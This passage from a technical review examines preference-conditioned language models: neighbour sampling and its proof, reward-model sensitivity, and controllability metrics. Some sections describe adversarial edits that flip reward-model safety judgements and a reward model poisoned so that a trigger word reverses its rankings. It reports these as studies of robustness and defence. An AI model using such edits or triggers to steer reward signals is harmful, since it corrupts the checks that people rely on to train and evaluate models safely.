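| Model and prompts | GPT-4o-mini, 10° | GPT-4o-mini, 45° | Claude, 10° | Claude, 45° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
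| DPA, UltraFeedback | 55.1% | 69.1% | 53.4% | 57.6% |
| DPA, HelpSteer | 56.1% | 64.3% | 54.9% | 52.2% |
| DPA, HelpSteer2 | 54.9% | 68.8% | 50.7% | 60.9% |
| DPO, UltraFeedback | 51.5% | 51.7% | 50.5% | 52.5% |
| DPO, HelpSteer | 51.7% | 54.5% | 52.1% | 52.4% |
| DPO, HelpSteer2 | 53.0% | 54.5% | 49.7% | 51.5% |
| SFT, UltraFeedback | 51.8% | 52.4% | 53.8% | 50.6% |
| SFT, HelpSteer | 54.3% | 59.8% | 51.0% | 54.0% |
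| SFT, HelpSteer2 | 52.1% | 94.3% | 52.3% | 83.5% |

According to GPT-4o-mini, the advantage for the DPA model grows as the request moves away from the training range, as Mao and colleagues predicted. For the DPO model it stays small, with averages of 52% to 53%. On UltraFeedback, the SFT model's advantage hardly changes with the angle, but on HelpSteer2 it grows by 42 points, by far the steepest rise.

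Claude's verdicts are less favourable to RPS. On HelpSteer, the DPA win rate stays near 58% or 59% from 15° to 35°, then falls to about 52% at 40° and 45°, where the coverage gap should matter most. On UltraFeedback, it dips to 50.3% at 25° and then recovers. For the SFT model on UltraFeedback, the win rate falls from 53.8% to 50.6% over the range. But Claude's verdicts match GPT-4o-mini's on the most striking result, the SFT model on HelpSteer2.

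Human raters also agree with that result. Mao and colleagues hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to compare HelpSteer2 answers at 20° and 45°. Three workers judged each pair by majority vote.

| Direction | DPA | DPO | SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20° | 50.6% | 52.9% | 55.6% |
| 45° | 72.1% | 50.4% | 85.5% |

The workers' comparisons are the best evidence that the larger gains at 45° are not a quirk of one automated judge, but the pay was one cent per comparison, which leaves little incentive to read two long answers closely. Workers were also told to judge verbosity by how *appropriate* an answer's length was, and not to favour needlessly long answers. In the reward model, a higher verbosity score just means a wordier answer, so the workers were judging a somewhat different preference from the one the models received.

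Some of the smaller differences could easily be chance. A win rate near 50% has a standard error of roughly 2.2 percentage points with about 500 prompts, and about 1.1 with 2,000. A single DPO result of 52% on HelpSteer is therefore weak evidence, although RPS came out ahead in all 24 DPO results from GPT-4o-mini.

The GPT-4o-mini results are also oddly smooth. On HelpSteer and HelpSteer2, the win rate rises at every 5° step for every model (42 of 42 steps), often by only a few tenths of a point. Random variation of two points should have reversed some of these rises. Reusing the same prompts and random seeds in every direction might explain part of the regularity. Claude's win rates on the same datasets move up and down, as expected with random variation.

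Mao and colleagues also give two different averages for the SFT model on HelpSteer2, 65.4% in their summary table and 67.3% in their text. The eight directional results average 68.0%. Their summary figure for DPA on UltraFeedback, 58.7%, is also a point below the average of its eight results. None of these discrepancies changes the overall findings, but they make differences of a point or two harder to trust.

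A larger concern is how much the gains depend on the settings. Mao and colleagues varied the number of neighbours and the maximum angle on HelpSteer2, and averaged the win rates over eight directions.

| Setting | DPA | DPO | SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 neighbours within 30° | 54.3% | 49.4% | 56.4% |
| 4 neighbours within 30° | 56.4% | 49.6% | 56.2% |
| 5 neighbours within 20° | 54.8% | 48.5% | 55.7% |
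| 5 neighbours within 30° | 60.8% | 53.5% | 67.3% |
| 5 neighbours within 40° | 57.9% | 50.1% | 55.9% |

The main experiment used five neighbours within 30°, an angle chosen in pilot tests. This setting is the best for every model, and for the DPO model it is the only one with a clear gain. For the SFT model, changing the maximum angle by 10° either way removes about two thirds of the gain. A developer applying RPS to a new model might not find the right setting, and should probably expect gains closer to those in the other four rows.

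### A gap in the proof

Mao and colleagues also offer a proof that RPS beats the baseline on average if nearby directions correspond to better-trained regions of the model and an answer's score changes smoothly when the preference turns by a small angle. They call both conditions mild.

To make the argument precise, let v be the user's direction, vᵢ a neighbouring direction, Y an answer the model writes under v, and Yᵢ an answer it writes under vᵢ. The proof compares two scores:

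- S = v·r(x, Y), the score of the target's answer under the target direction.
- Sᵢ = vᵢ·r(x, Yᵢ), the score of the neighbour's answer under the *neighbour's own* direction.

The better-trained condition then means that Sᵢ stochastically dominates S, that is, Sᵢ is at least as likely as S to exceed any given threshold.

The best of five answers falls below a threshold only if all five do, and for independent answers that probability is the product of the five separate probabilities. Suppose an answer written for the target has a 50% chance of falling below some threshold and an answer written for a neighbour has a 40% chance. The best of five then falls below it 3.1% of the time for the baseline and 1.0% of the time for RPS. The same reasoning applies at every threshold, so the best of five has a higher average score under RPS.

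But RPS scores each neighbour's answer under the user's direction, as v·r(x, Yᵢ), rather than returning the answer with the highest Sᵢ. This score can be much lower than Sᵢ. Here is an invented case with a target of 45° and a neighbour at 15°.

| Answer (helpfulness, verbosity) | Score at 15° | Score at 45° |
|---|---|---|
| Written for 15°: (90, 20) | 92.1 | 77.8 |
| Written for 45°: (65, 60) | 78.3 | 88.4 |

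The neighbour's answer scores 92.1 under its own direction, higher than the target's answer at 88.4, so the dominance condition holds. But the user at 45° is better off with the target's answer, which scores 88.4 for them, while the neighbour's scores 77.8. If all five neighbours gave answers like this neighbour's, RPS would lose every time.

The smoothness condition is supposed to connect the two scores. It allows an answer's score to change by up to Rα when the preference turns by α radians, where R is the largest possible length of the score vector. A valid proof would have to subtract that amount from the neighbours' advantage, but Mao and colleagues never do. When the vector holds two scores from 0 to 100, R can be as large as 141, so a turn of 30° (0.52 radians) allows a change of up to 74 points. Requiring the neighbours to be better by more than the allowed change would repair the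 proof, but few neighbours would qualify.

The condition can also fail when the neighbours are better. The components of a direction add up to 1.41 at 45° but 1.22 at 15°, which lowers every score at 15°. An answer that scores 66 on both objectives is worth 80.8 at 15°, while one that scores 60 on both is worth 84.9 at 45°, so the worse answer ranks higher in the proof's comparison.

In an appendix, Mao and colleagues describe the dominance as holding "along" the target direction, which would mean comparing both answers under the user's own weights. The proof works under that reading, but it assumes most of its conclusion. If each neighbour's answers already suit the user better than the target's answers do, it is unsurprising that the best of five does too. The proof can't establish whether neighbours have this property, which has to be tested empirically.

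The further claim that the gain in average score grows with the number of neighbours is false in general. Suppose every answer is either good or bad, and answers sampled from neighbours are good 60% of the time, while those sampled from the target direction are good 50% of the time. With one answer each, RPS leads by 10 percentage points. With five answers each, the chance of at least one good answer is 99.0% for RPS and 96.9% for the target direction, so the lead falls to 2.1 points. The lead shrinks because, with enough samples, either method will almost certainly find a good answer.

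### Better neighbours or more varied ones

If the proof doesn't explain the gains, Mao and colleagues' case for the coverage gap must rest on the pattern of results, which gives it some support. The DPA model is the only one with a known range of training directions, and its gains grow with distance from that range on all three datasets when GPT-4o-mini is the judge. Human raters saw the same growth on HelpSteer2. The DPO model, which has no such range, shows little trend.

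The SFT model is the main problem for the coverage-gap explanation. It had the largest gain in the experiment, but it was not trained on preference weights, so it had no training preferences for 45° to be far from. Mao and colleagues suggest that RPS gives useful guidance to models that lack training on preferences, which is plausible but is a different explanation.

The 30° limit creates another problem, because neighbours can fall within DPA's training range only for targets up to 30°. For a target of 45°, the neighbour closest to that range is at 15°. Between 30° and 45°, where no neighbour is in the training range, the DPA win rate on UltraFeedback has its steepest rise, from 59.3% to 69.1%. Requests at 15° may still work better than requests at 45°, but the DPA training data gives no direct evidence of this.

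Greater variety among the five answers could explain much of the gain, even if no neighbour is better on average. Five answers to requests with different verbosity weights will probably vary more in length than five answers to the same request, and the best of a varied group tends to score higher than the best of a uniform one.

Suppose scores follow a bell curve with the same average for both methods, but with a standard deviation of 4 points for the baseline and 6 for RPS. The best of five answers is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, which is 4.7 points for the baseline and 7.0 for RPS. RPS would have the higher-scoring answer about 68% of the time. RPS's highest win rate with the DPA model was 69%.

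Variety in length would also produce gains that grow with the angle. Verbosity has a weight of 0.17 at 10°, where differences in length barely affect the score, and 0.71 at 45°, where a candidate can win just by being wordier. A model that barely responds to the weights would write similar answers for all five neighbours and gain almost nothing, which may be what happened with the DPO model. The drop in win rates at 40° also fits this explanation, since some of the five answers would then be too far from what the user wanted to have much chance of winning.

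The examples Mao and colleagues print are consistent with this. When the DPO model is asked for synonyms of "beautiful" at 45°, the baseline answer gives ten and a short explanation, while the RPS answer lists fifty. The judge preferred the fifty, which is reasonable for a user who asked for length. In the SFT example, the question is "explain master slave replication nsql", which probably refers to NoSQL databases, but both answers discuss NSQ, a messaging platform. The judge preferred the more detailed answer, so detail seems to have mattered more than whether the answer addressed the question.

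RPS may work by finding better-trained requests or by producing more varied answers. The difference doesn't matter to a user, but it matters a great deal for judging the model's stability. If variety explains the gains, they are not evidence that the model performs badly at the target direction. Taking neighbours from only one side of the target could help distinguish the two explanations. For the DPA model at 45°, if RPS works by finding better-trained requests, neighbours between 15° and 45° should do well and those between 45° and 75° should do badly. If both sides helped about equally, variety would be the better explanation. Another test would be to give the baseline more variety, for example by sampling with more randomness, and see how much of the gap closes.

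There is also some doubt about which scores RPS used to pick its answers. Mao and colleagues report taking the reward model's first output as helpfulness and its sixth as verbosity. Haoxiang Wang, who developed the reward model, lists verbosity as the fifth output and UltraFeedback's overall quality score as the sixth. This would be an easy mistake, because the reward model's prompt template names six attributes, with verbosity last.

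Wang's sample output shows how much this could matter. A one-line list of synonyms for "beautiful" scores 69 for helpfulness, 36 for verbosity and 64 for overall quality. At 45° its weighted score is 74 with the verbosity rating and 94 with the quality rating. If Mao and colleagues did use the sixth output, both methods selected answers for general quality and gave no direct reward for length. The comparison between them would still be fair, but step 3 would no longer be choosing by the user's stated preference. The gains would then reflect variety in quality more than variety in length. (Even the first output isn't quite DPA's training objective, since Wang and colleagues had averaged four UltraFeedback ratings for helpfulness instead of using HelpSteer's.)

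The DPA model could also have learned to read the desired length from the helpfulness number alone, because the helpfulness and verbosity weights always moved together in training. A helpfulness weight of 100 came with a verbosity weight of 0, and a helpfulness weight of 71 came with −71, so a low helpfulness number always meant that the answer should be short. At 45° the request is "helpfulness*71 + verbosity*71", which differs from the strongest training request for brevity only by a minus sign. A model that ignored the sign of the verbosity weight would write a short answer for someone who wanted a long one.

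RPS would help in that case, because neighbours at smaller angles have higher helpfulness numbers, which the model associates with longer answers. This would be a real coverage gap, and worse than a gradual loss of quality, because the model would do the opposite of what the user asked. Comparing the average length of DPA's answers at −45°, 0° and 45° would show whether this happens.

### A large turn and a small one

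These results don't show how a model responds to a small change in the request. The 30° limit allows a shift from 50/50 to 79/21, which is a large change in preference. RPS would be useful if a model gave poor answers across a wide region, and that could happen without its answers changing suddenly from one request to the next.

The win rates also can't show how far quality falls. The rise from 55% to 69% between 10° and 45° might mean that the baseline's answers get much worse, or that they stay just as good while RPS improves. A judge who only picks a winner doesn't record by how much it won. Average weighted scores for the baseline at each angle would be more informative than more head-to-head comparisons.

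In one check, Mao and colleagues took answers that the models had already written for HelpSteer2, rotated the preference by 5° or 10°, and recalculated each answer's weighted score from the same reward-model ratings. Across the three models, the old and new scores correlated at 0.98 to 0.99 after the 5° rotation and 0.93 to 0.96 after the 10° rotation. Mao and colleagues present this as support for the smoothness condition in their proof.

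This check tests only the scoring, because the models generated no new answers for it. A model that switched from a good answer to a terrible one after a 5° turn in the requested preference would still pass, because the terrible answer would not be included in the calculation.

High correlations are also close to inevitable at such small angles. After a turn of Δ, an answer's new score is cos Δ times its old score plus sin Δ times its score along the perpendicular direction. At 5° those factors are 0.996 and 0.087, so the new score is nearly the same as the old one. At 30° they are 0.87 and 0.50. If scores along the two directions vary independently, the correlation at 30° would be only about 0.6 to 0.7. This assumption fits the reported correlations at both 5° and 10° for all three models. RPS can tolerate the lower correlation because it rescores every answer under the user's own direction,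 but the proof cannot, because it treats the old and new scores as interchangeable.

The results for the SFT model on HelpSteer2 come closest to showing instability. With Claude as the judge, RPS wins 52.4% of the time at 35°, 69.4% at 40° and 83.5% at 45°. Moving from 35° to 40° changes the weights only from 59/41 to 54/46, yet the win rate jumps by 17 points, several times what chance would explain. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, it jumps by 12 points over the same step. Something about the answers probably changes quickly there, but the baseline's answers could be getting worse, the neighbours' answers could be getting better, or both.

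Comparing the model's average weighted scores over repeated samples at 35° and 40° on the same prompts would show whether this is instability. With weights that add up to 1, moving from 35° to 40° shifts only about 4.4% of the weight, so a drop of clearly more than 4.4 points out of 100 would mean that the answers at 40° were worse than they needed to be.

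## Small changes that reverse a reward model's judgement

Mao and colleagues chose their answers with the same reward model that Wang and colleagues used to train the DPA model. If a reward model like this is unstable, a language model can look unstable even when nothing is wrong with its answers.

The logistic rule used to train reward models is called the Bradley–Terry model. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2025) shows that under this rule a tiny change in one preference can cause a large change in another.

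### Strong preferences in opposite directions

Take three answers i, j and k with scores sᵢ, sⱼ and sₖ. Under Bradley–Terry, the chance that a person prefers i to j is σ(sᵢ − sⱼ). The inverse of σ is the logit, ln(p/(1 − p)), so the logit of each preference is a difference between two scores. Since sᵢ − sⱼ = (sᵢ − sₖ) + (sₖ − sⱼ),

p(i over j) = σ( logit p(i over k) + logit p(k over j) ).

Once a reward model has learned how answer i compares with answer k, and how k compares with answer j, its prediction for i against j is fixed, even if nobody compared those two directly.

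| p(k over j) | p(i over k) | p(i over j) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.67 |
| 0.02 | 0.999 | 0.95 |
| 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.51 |

When the known preferences are strong, raising p(i over k) from 0.98 to 0.99 moves the prediction by 17 percentage points. In a sample of 100 comparisons, that rise is a difference of one vote. A one-point rise moves the prediction by only one point when the known preferences are moderate.

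Differentiating the formula gives the rate at which p(i over j) changes with p(i over k):

p(i over j) · (1 − p(i over j)) / [ p(i over k) · (1 − p(i over k)) ].

As p(i over k) approaches 0 or 1, the denominator approaches zero, so the rate is large if p(i over j) stays near 0.5. The rate is about 13 in the first row of the table, 22 in the second and 1.04 in the fourth. For the rate to be large, one of the two known preferences has to be above 0.5 and the other below it. If p(k over j) were 0.98 instead of 0.02, p(i over j) would be above 0.999 whether p(i over k) was 0.98 or 0.99.

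Xu and Kankanhalli call one preference M-sensitive to another if it changes more than M times as fast. Their main theorem puts no upper limit on M. However large M is, once p(i over k) is close enough to 1, some value of p(k over j) makes p(i over j) M-sensitive to it. The theorem covers other smooth rules based on score differences as well as Bradley–Terry. Extreme cases are rare if preferences are not concentrated near 0 and 1. By their formula, if the two known preferences were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the rate would exceed 2 in 7.4% of cases and 10 in 0.3%. (Their own worked example contains a slip: it gives p(i over j) as about 0.96 when p(i over k) is 0.9999, but the formula gives 0.995.)

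The scores themselves change smoothly. Moving p(i over k) from 0.98 to 0.999 means raising sᵢ by 3.0 points, which increases the gap between i and j by the same amount. But the two values of sᵢ are hard to tell apart from people's votes, since both predict that nearly everyone prefers i to k. Reinforcement learning uses the scores directly, so an error of this size affects training.

Xu and Kankanhalli extend the analysis to the Plackett–Luce model, which predicts whole rankings. Each answer's probability of being ranked first is proportional to the exponential of its score, and each later place is filled the same way from the remaining answers. They prove that for every M above 1, the sensitive region is smaller for rankings of three or more answers than for pairs. At M = 2, the region covers less than 4.2% of the possible values for these longer rankings, compared with 7.4% for pairs. They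 suggest that collecting longer rankings would make reward models more robust, but would cost more.

But the theorem is about the probability of a complete ranking. For any two answers, a Plackett–Luce model gives the same preference as a Bradley–Terry model with the same scores, so a comparison between two answers is exactly as sensitive as before. Longer rankings might still help because they include direct comparisons between i and j.

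### Tests on trained models

Strong preferences are common in at least one large reward model. Xu and Kankanhalli ran Nvidia's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward on 8,552 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset. For 57% of the pairs, the predicted preference was below 10% or at least 90%. For an older, much smaller reward model from OpenAssistant, the figure was 18%.

They then used the 70B model to build an example from a conversation in which the user asks for help with harming someone. The safe reply asks why the user wants to know, and an edited version of it adds one sentence expressing reluctance to answer. The two harmful replies differ in how much detail they give.

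| Comparison | Probability |
|---|---|
| Safe reply over detailed harmful reply | 0.9993 |
| Edited safe reply over detailed harmful reply | 0.9820 |
| Detailed harmful reply over brief harmful reply | 0.0141 |
| Safe reply over brief harmful reply | 0.9526 |
| Edited safe reply over brief harmful reply | 0.4378 |

One added sentence made the reward model score the safe reply below a harmful one. But any model that gives each answer a single score follows the Bradley–Terry relation exactly, so the first three probabilities determine the last two, and the example illustrates the formula without testing it. It is more surprising that the added sentence lowered the safe reply's score by 3.3 points, and Xu and Kankanhalli treat the reason as outside the scope of their study. They also wrote the replies to produce this result, so we can't tell from the example how often such reversals happen.

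Their other experiment tested whether language models trained on strong preferences behave similarly. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO on made-up preferences among a dog, a cat and a bird. In each dataset, 99% of the examples comparing the first animal with the second favoured the first. The share favouring the second over the third varied from 0 to 100% in steps of five points, and no example compared the first with the third. Fairly small changes in this share moved the trained model's preference between the first and third from near 0 to near 1. When the 99% was replaced by 50%, the model's preference changed more nearly in proportion to the data. However, some of the large changes happened where the theory doesn't predict them, and Xu and Kankanhalli suspect that the model's existing biases and training difficulties caused this.

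### How often rewording reverses a judgement

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026), a student project at ETH Zürich, measures how easily edits can reverse a reward model's choice between a better and a worse answer. Some edits gradually reword both answers, while others add a cautionary sentence to the better answer and a reassuring one to the worse. The researchers used safety conversations from Anthropic's dataset and factual questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. They edited only pairs that the reward model had ranked correctly, and the table gives the share of rankings they reversed.

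| Reward model | Safety, reworded | Safety, added sentences | Facts, reworded | Facts, added sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | 41.0% | 36.0% | 63.1% | 85.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen3-4B | 37.8% | 33.1% | 64.1% | 71.9% |
| Beaver-7B | 53.2% | 76.0% | 60.0% | 99.4% |
| Poisoned-Reward-7B | 30.7% | 26.6% | 27.7% | 23.9% |

The last model comes from earlier research, where its developers corrupted the training data so that a particular word in the prompt would reverse its judgements. That word reversed 92.5% of its correct judgements on safety and 96.9% on facts. This shows that the attack works, but we can learn little from it about ordinary reward models.

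The other rates are also far higher than a user would meet by chance, because the researchers searched for edits that worked. They reworded each pair for up to fifteen rounds, stopping if the judgement reversed, and tried up to five pairs of added sentences. Many of the original judgements were probably weak too. Before the edits, the models ranked only 53% to 74% of the safety conversation pairs correctly, where guessing would give 50%. On the factual questions, the first three models ranked only 14% to 28% correctly.

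It is also unclear how often the better answer was still better after the edits. GPT-4o was told to preserve the meaning when rewording, but the study reports no human ratings of the edited pairs. The added sentences are especially doubtful, because a careful reader has some reason to trust an answer less if it ends by warning that it may be misleading.

Edits that don't target a particular model do less damage. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) applied 28 fixed kinds of edit, from paraphrases to typing errors, to a standard test of reward models. A single automatic paraphrase lowered the accuracy of a conventionally trained reward model by 5 to 12 percentage points, depending on the subject. Across all the edits, the loss was 9 to 21 points. These net losses undercount reversals, because a wrong judgement that becomes right cancels out a right one that becomes wrong. They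 are still a better guide to the effect of everyday rewording than results from a search for edits that fool a particular model.

Training can create this kind of instability. Bradley–Terry training requires a winner and a loser in every pair, even when two answers are equally good. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) gives an example in which a reward model scored two correct answers to the same question, "Color cinematography" and "Color motion-picture photography", at 7.469 and 7.719. A training method that pairs the highest-scoring answer with the lowest then treated one as better and pushed their scores further apart. The reward model could learn to do this only from the wording.

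### Correcting the scores

The ETH researchers tried to repair the reward models without retraining them. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large set, here 16,384. Edited answers activated some features far more than unedited ones did, and the researchers used this in two ways:

- **Feature steering** finds the 200 features that rise most under the edits and all but switches them off. The reward model then computes its score from the altered activity.
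- **Residual correction** leaves the reward model alone and adds a learned adjustment to its score. The adjustment is a weighted sum of the features, trained to restore the right order for edited pairs and to stay near zero for unedited ones.

The next table shows results for reworded safety conversations. RewardBench 2 is a general test of reward models that covers skills such as mathematics and factual accuracy.

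| Reward model and method | Reversals corrected | Unedited pairs still correct | RewardBench 2, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama, steering | 29.5% | 85.8% | 87.0%, 81.4% |
| Skywork-Llama, residual | 20.5% | 93.8% | 87.0%, 87.1% |
| Skywork-Qwen, steering | 44.0% | 76.8% | 83.0%, 59.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen, residual | 33.3% | 93.5% | 83.0%, 83.0% |

Residual correction works much better against added sentences than against rewording, correcting 81% to 100% of the reversals that added sentences caused on the safety conversations. Rewording is more relevant to preference-conditioned models, since two similar requests will often produce two wordings of the same answer. For both Skywork models, most of the reversals caused by rewording remained after correction.

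Residual correction probably harms accuracy less than the third column suggests. That column includes only pairs the reward model had ranked correctly, so it starts at 100% and can only fall. The RewardBench 2 scores, which also reflect mistakes that the correction happens to fix, barely changed.

Steering is much more harmful. It cut Skywork-Qwen's accuracy on mathematics from 73% to 37%, though accuracy on safety rose slightly. A likely reason is that steering replaces the model's internal activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction, which may lack information that matters for mathematics because the autoencoder was trained only on Anthropic's conversations.

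A control experiment casts doubt on whether steering against rewording depends on which features are switched off. On the poisoned model, switching off the 200 selected features corrected 35.4% of the reversals, and switching off 200 random features corrected 34.8%. The search stopped as soon as a judgement reversed, so many of these pairs were probably almost tied, and any disturbance would reverse some of them again. The choice of features did matter for the planted word, where steering corrected 95% of reversals and switching off random features corrected 14%.

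Wu and colleagues instead trained a reward model to give similar scores to an answer and its paraphrase. This reduced the drop in accuracy under all their edits from 16.6 to 8.7 points on difficult conversations and from 20.7 to 15.8 on reasoning, but accuracy on the unedited test fell by 2 to 6 points. The drop under paraphrasing itself hardly changed on difficult conversations (6.6 to 6.4 points) and grew slightly on reasoning, so most of the benefit came from kinds of edit the model had not trained on.

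### Telling the scorer's errors from the model's

These experiments changed the learned comparisons or the answers, not a user's weights. They are relevant here because developers use the same kind of reward model to train preference-conditioned models, select their answers and grade them.

An unstable scorer can easily affect the comparison between two answers more than a small change in the weights does. If a user gives helpfulness 80% of the weight, an error of 0.05 in one answer's helpfulness score changes the gap between the two weighted scores by 0.04. Moving two percentage points of weight changes that gap by at most 0.04.

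Suppose a language model answers an 80/20 request well, then gives the same answer in slightly different words at 78/22, and the weighted score drops by 0.2. The score could drop the same way if the model had switched to a worse answer. One way to tell the two cases apart is to reword the first answer several times without changing its content and score every version. If those scores also vary by 0.2, the drop is not evidence against the language model. Sampling the language model repeatedly doesn't replace this check, because if the model consistently uses one wording at 80/20 and another at 78/22, averaging over samples doesn't remove the reward model's error.

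Whether the scorer is given the requested preference also matters. The reward model in Wang and colleagues' system isn't given the preference weights, so changing them can't change the score of an unchanged answer. When a judge is given the preference in its prompt, a change to the prompt can change the score of the same answer. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested 24 reward models on requests that call for a particular style, such as a formal and concise answer. Each test had four candidate answers and three wordings of the same request. The model that was most accurate on pairs chose the better-suited answer 70% of the time, but it ranked all four answers identically under all three wordings in only 58% of cases. This standard is strict, since swapping third and fourth place counts as a failure. Still, Qwen3-235B, a much larger general-purpose model that was asked to rank the answers directly,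 met it only 16% of the time.

A held-out scorer, one that was not used to train the model or select its answers, is a useful check. The evaluation of MAESTRO, a method for choosing training preferences, includes such scorers. If a drop in score appears only under the original scorer, that scorer is probably at fault. If the drop also appears under the held-out scorer, the original scorer's own quirks are a less likely explanation, but the two scorers may share a bias.

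Reward models may share biases. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) wrote pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature, such as length, jargon or vagueness. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. The reward models' preferences differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of cases on average, and in more than half for jargon and vagueness. Retraining on examples that penalised these features lowered the average to 32.5%, although disagreement rose slightly for flattery and list formatting. All four reward models had been trained on the same preference data, so agreement among them would be weak evidence that they were right. The preferences of three general-purpose models used as judges also differed from people's, most of all on length and vagueness. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer et al. (2025) found that such judges' preferences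 don't correlate with concrete measures of safety, knowledge or instruction following.

A language model can also learn the faults of the reward model used to train it. Hong et al. (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, found that training with more robust reward models produced language models that scored better under a separate "gold" preference model. An unstable reward model may therefore have taught a language model to give worse answers at some preference weights, in which case a drop in scores from a held-out scorer would reflect a real decline in quality.

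Human ratings can rule out biases that only automated scorers share, but they are too imprecise to detect small drops. With 100 pairs, a preference near 50% has a standard error of five percentage points. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* shows that even with a larger collection of votes, from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers, removing a very small, deliberately chosen share can change which models rank highest.

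Raters also have their own preferences, and few people can judge an answer as though they gave helpfulness a weight of exactly 78%. It is more practical to ask them which answer is more helpful, then apply the weights arithmetically. A program can measure brevity by counting words, without raters or a reward model.

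## Whether standard scores detect a model that ignores or misreads the preference

Even a reliable scorer grades only one answer at a time, so to judge how well a model follows preferences, researchers have to collect its results at many weightings and summarise them in a few metrics. Most of these metrics come from multi-objective optimisation, which aims to find a good set of solutions, regardless of which weighting produced each one. But the weighting matters a great deal to a user who asks for 80% helpfulness and gets the answer meant for 20%.

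### What the scores measure

Five scores matter here. All of them start from a model's average outcomes at a range of weightings.

- Hypervolume needs a reference point that is worse than every outcome. Each outcome defines a box between itself and that point, and the hypervolume is the total volume the boxes cover.
- Sparsity is the average squared gap between neighbouring outcomes, added up over the objectives. Researchers usually count a low value as good, because it means a finer choice of outcomes.
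- Expected utility takes, for each weighting, the highest weighted score that *any* of the model's outcomes would earn, and averages these over the weightings.
- Cosine similarity measures the angle between the list of weights and the list of results. It is 1 when the results are proportional to the weights.
- Spearman correlation, calculated separately for each objective, ranks the settings by the weight on that objective, ranks them again by the result on it, and correlates the two rankings. It runs from −1 to 1.

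The earlier two-answer example shows how these scores can fail. The helpful answer scores (1, 0) and the brief one (0, 1). Suppose one model always gives the better answer for the stated weights, a second always gives the worse one, and a third ignores the weights and always gives a compromise that scores (0.5, 0.5). The table assumes evenly spread weights and a reference point of (−0.1, −0.1).

| Model | Hypervolume | Expected utility | Weighted score delivered | Cosine similarity | Spearman |
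|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better answer every time | 0.21 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Worse answer every time | 0.21 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.33 | −0.87 |
| Always the compromise | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.88 | undefined |

The first two models produce the same two outcomes, so they have the same hypervolume, sparsity and expected utility, even though the second gives every user the wrong answer. Expected utility assumes that the model picks its best outcome for each user, so it can't detect a model that fails to do this. Hypervolume is highest for the model that ignores the request, because hypervolume is larger for outcomes in the middle of the range.

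Cosine similarity detects the second model but barely separates the first from the third. It also doesn't show the direction of an error, since the results (0.8, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.8) both score 0.95 for a 50/50 request. Only the Spearman correlation clearly separates all three models, but even the ideal model scores 0.87 rather than 1, because its results are flat on either side of the switch.

### Agents that cannot see the preference

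*Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (De las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues, 2026) tested the scores on trained agents, comparing one that receives the preference weights with two that don't. The agents are not language models but small game-playing networks that train in 3 to 17 minutes, so how well they follow the weights is weak evidence of how well a chatbot would. But studies of language models report some of the same scores, and a flaw in how a score is calculated affects those studies too.

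The games were Tetris, a version of Snake in which many snakes compete for food, and a simplified battle game between two teams of five. Each game had three objectives, which in Snake were eating food, eating the remains of dead snakes, and avoiding collisions. The conditioned agent trained on changing weights for these objectives and received the weights as an input. A second agent had the same training but no access to the weights. The third was ordinary PPO, trained on the game's usual single reward. The researchers trained 30 copies of each agent per game, kept the best performer, and ran the conditioned agent at 30 evenly spaced weight vectors.

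| Game and agent | Hypervolume | Sparsity (thousandths) | Expected utility | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle, conditioned | 0.37 | 7.2 | 1.69 | 0.85 |
| Battle, weights hidden | 0.34 | 0.6 | 1.65 | 0.76 |
| Battle, ordinary PPO | 1.33 | 0.4 | 2.31 | 0.79 |
| Snake, conditioned | 1.02 | 8.8 | 1.97 | 0.78 |
| Snake, weights hidden | 0.31 | 0.4 | 1.76 | 0.76 |
| Snake, ordinary PPO | 1.17 | 0.5 | 1.99 | 0.78 |
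| Tetris, conditioned | 0.43 | 23.4 | 5.82 | 0.72 |
| Tetris, weights hidden | 0.12 | 0.0 | 5.71 | 0.65 |
| Tetris, ordinary PPO | 0.13 | 0.1 | 5.68 | 0.65 |

In the battle game, hypervolume measured how well the agents played but not whether the preference controlled their play. PPO, which can't see the preference, has a hypervolume of 1.33, while the agent that can see it has 0.37. De las Heras Molins and colleagues rescaled each objective to run from 0 to 1 and put the reference point 0.1 beyond the worst results, so the largest possible hypervolume is about 1.1³, or 1.331. PPO could only come that close by scoring above 0.9 on all three objectives at once. PPO did play better, and most users would probably have been happier with it, whatever their weights.

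The agent with hidden weights makes a fairer comparison, since it differs from the conditioned agent only in what it receives. Hypervolume does better in this comparison. It is more than three times as high for the conditioned agent in Snake and Tetris, and fails to separate the two only in the battle game. Sparsity separates them in every game but ranks them in the wrong order. The agents without weights produce nearly the same outcome every time, so the gaps between their outcomes are tiny. Smaller gaps are usually read as better, which puts the only controllable agent last.

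Hypervolume can also rise while control gets worse. In *GraphAllocBench*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained agents to divide a city's resources among 100 kinds of demand, using three network designs. They also computed an ordering score, which is an average Spearman correlation rescaled to run from 0 to 1. On one problem, the simplest design had a hypervolume of 7.9 million and an ordering score of 0.82. The other two designs raised hypervolume to 25.2 and 33.7 million, but their ordering scores fell to 0.63 and 0.54. If 0.5 means no correlation, the design with the highest hypervolume hardly followed the weights. The other two problems of this size showed the same pattern less strongly.

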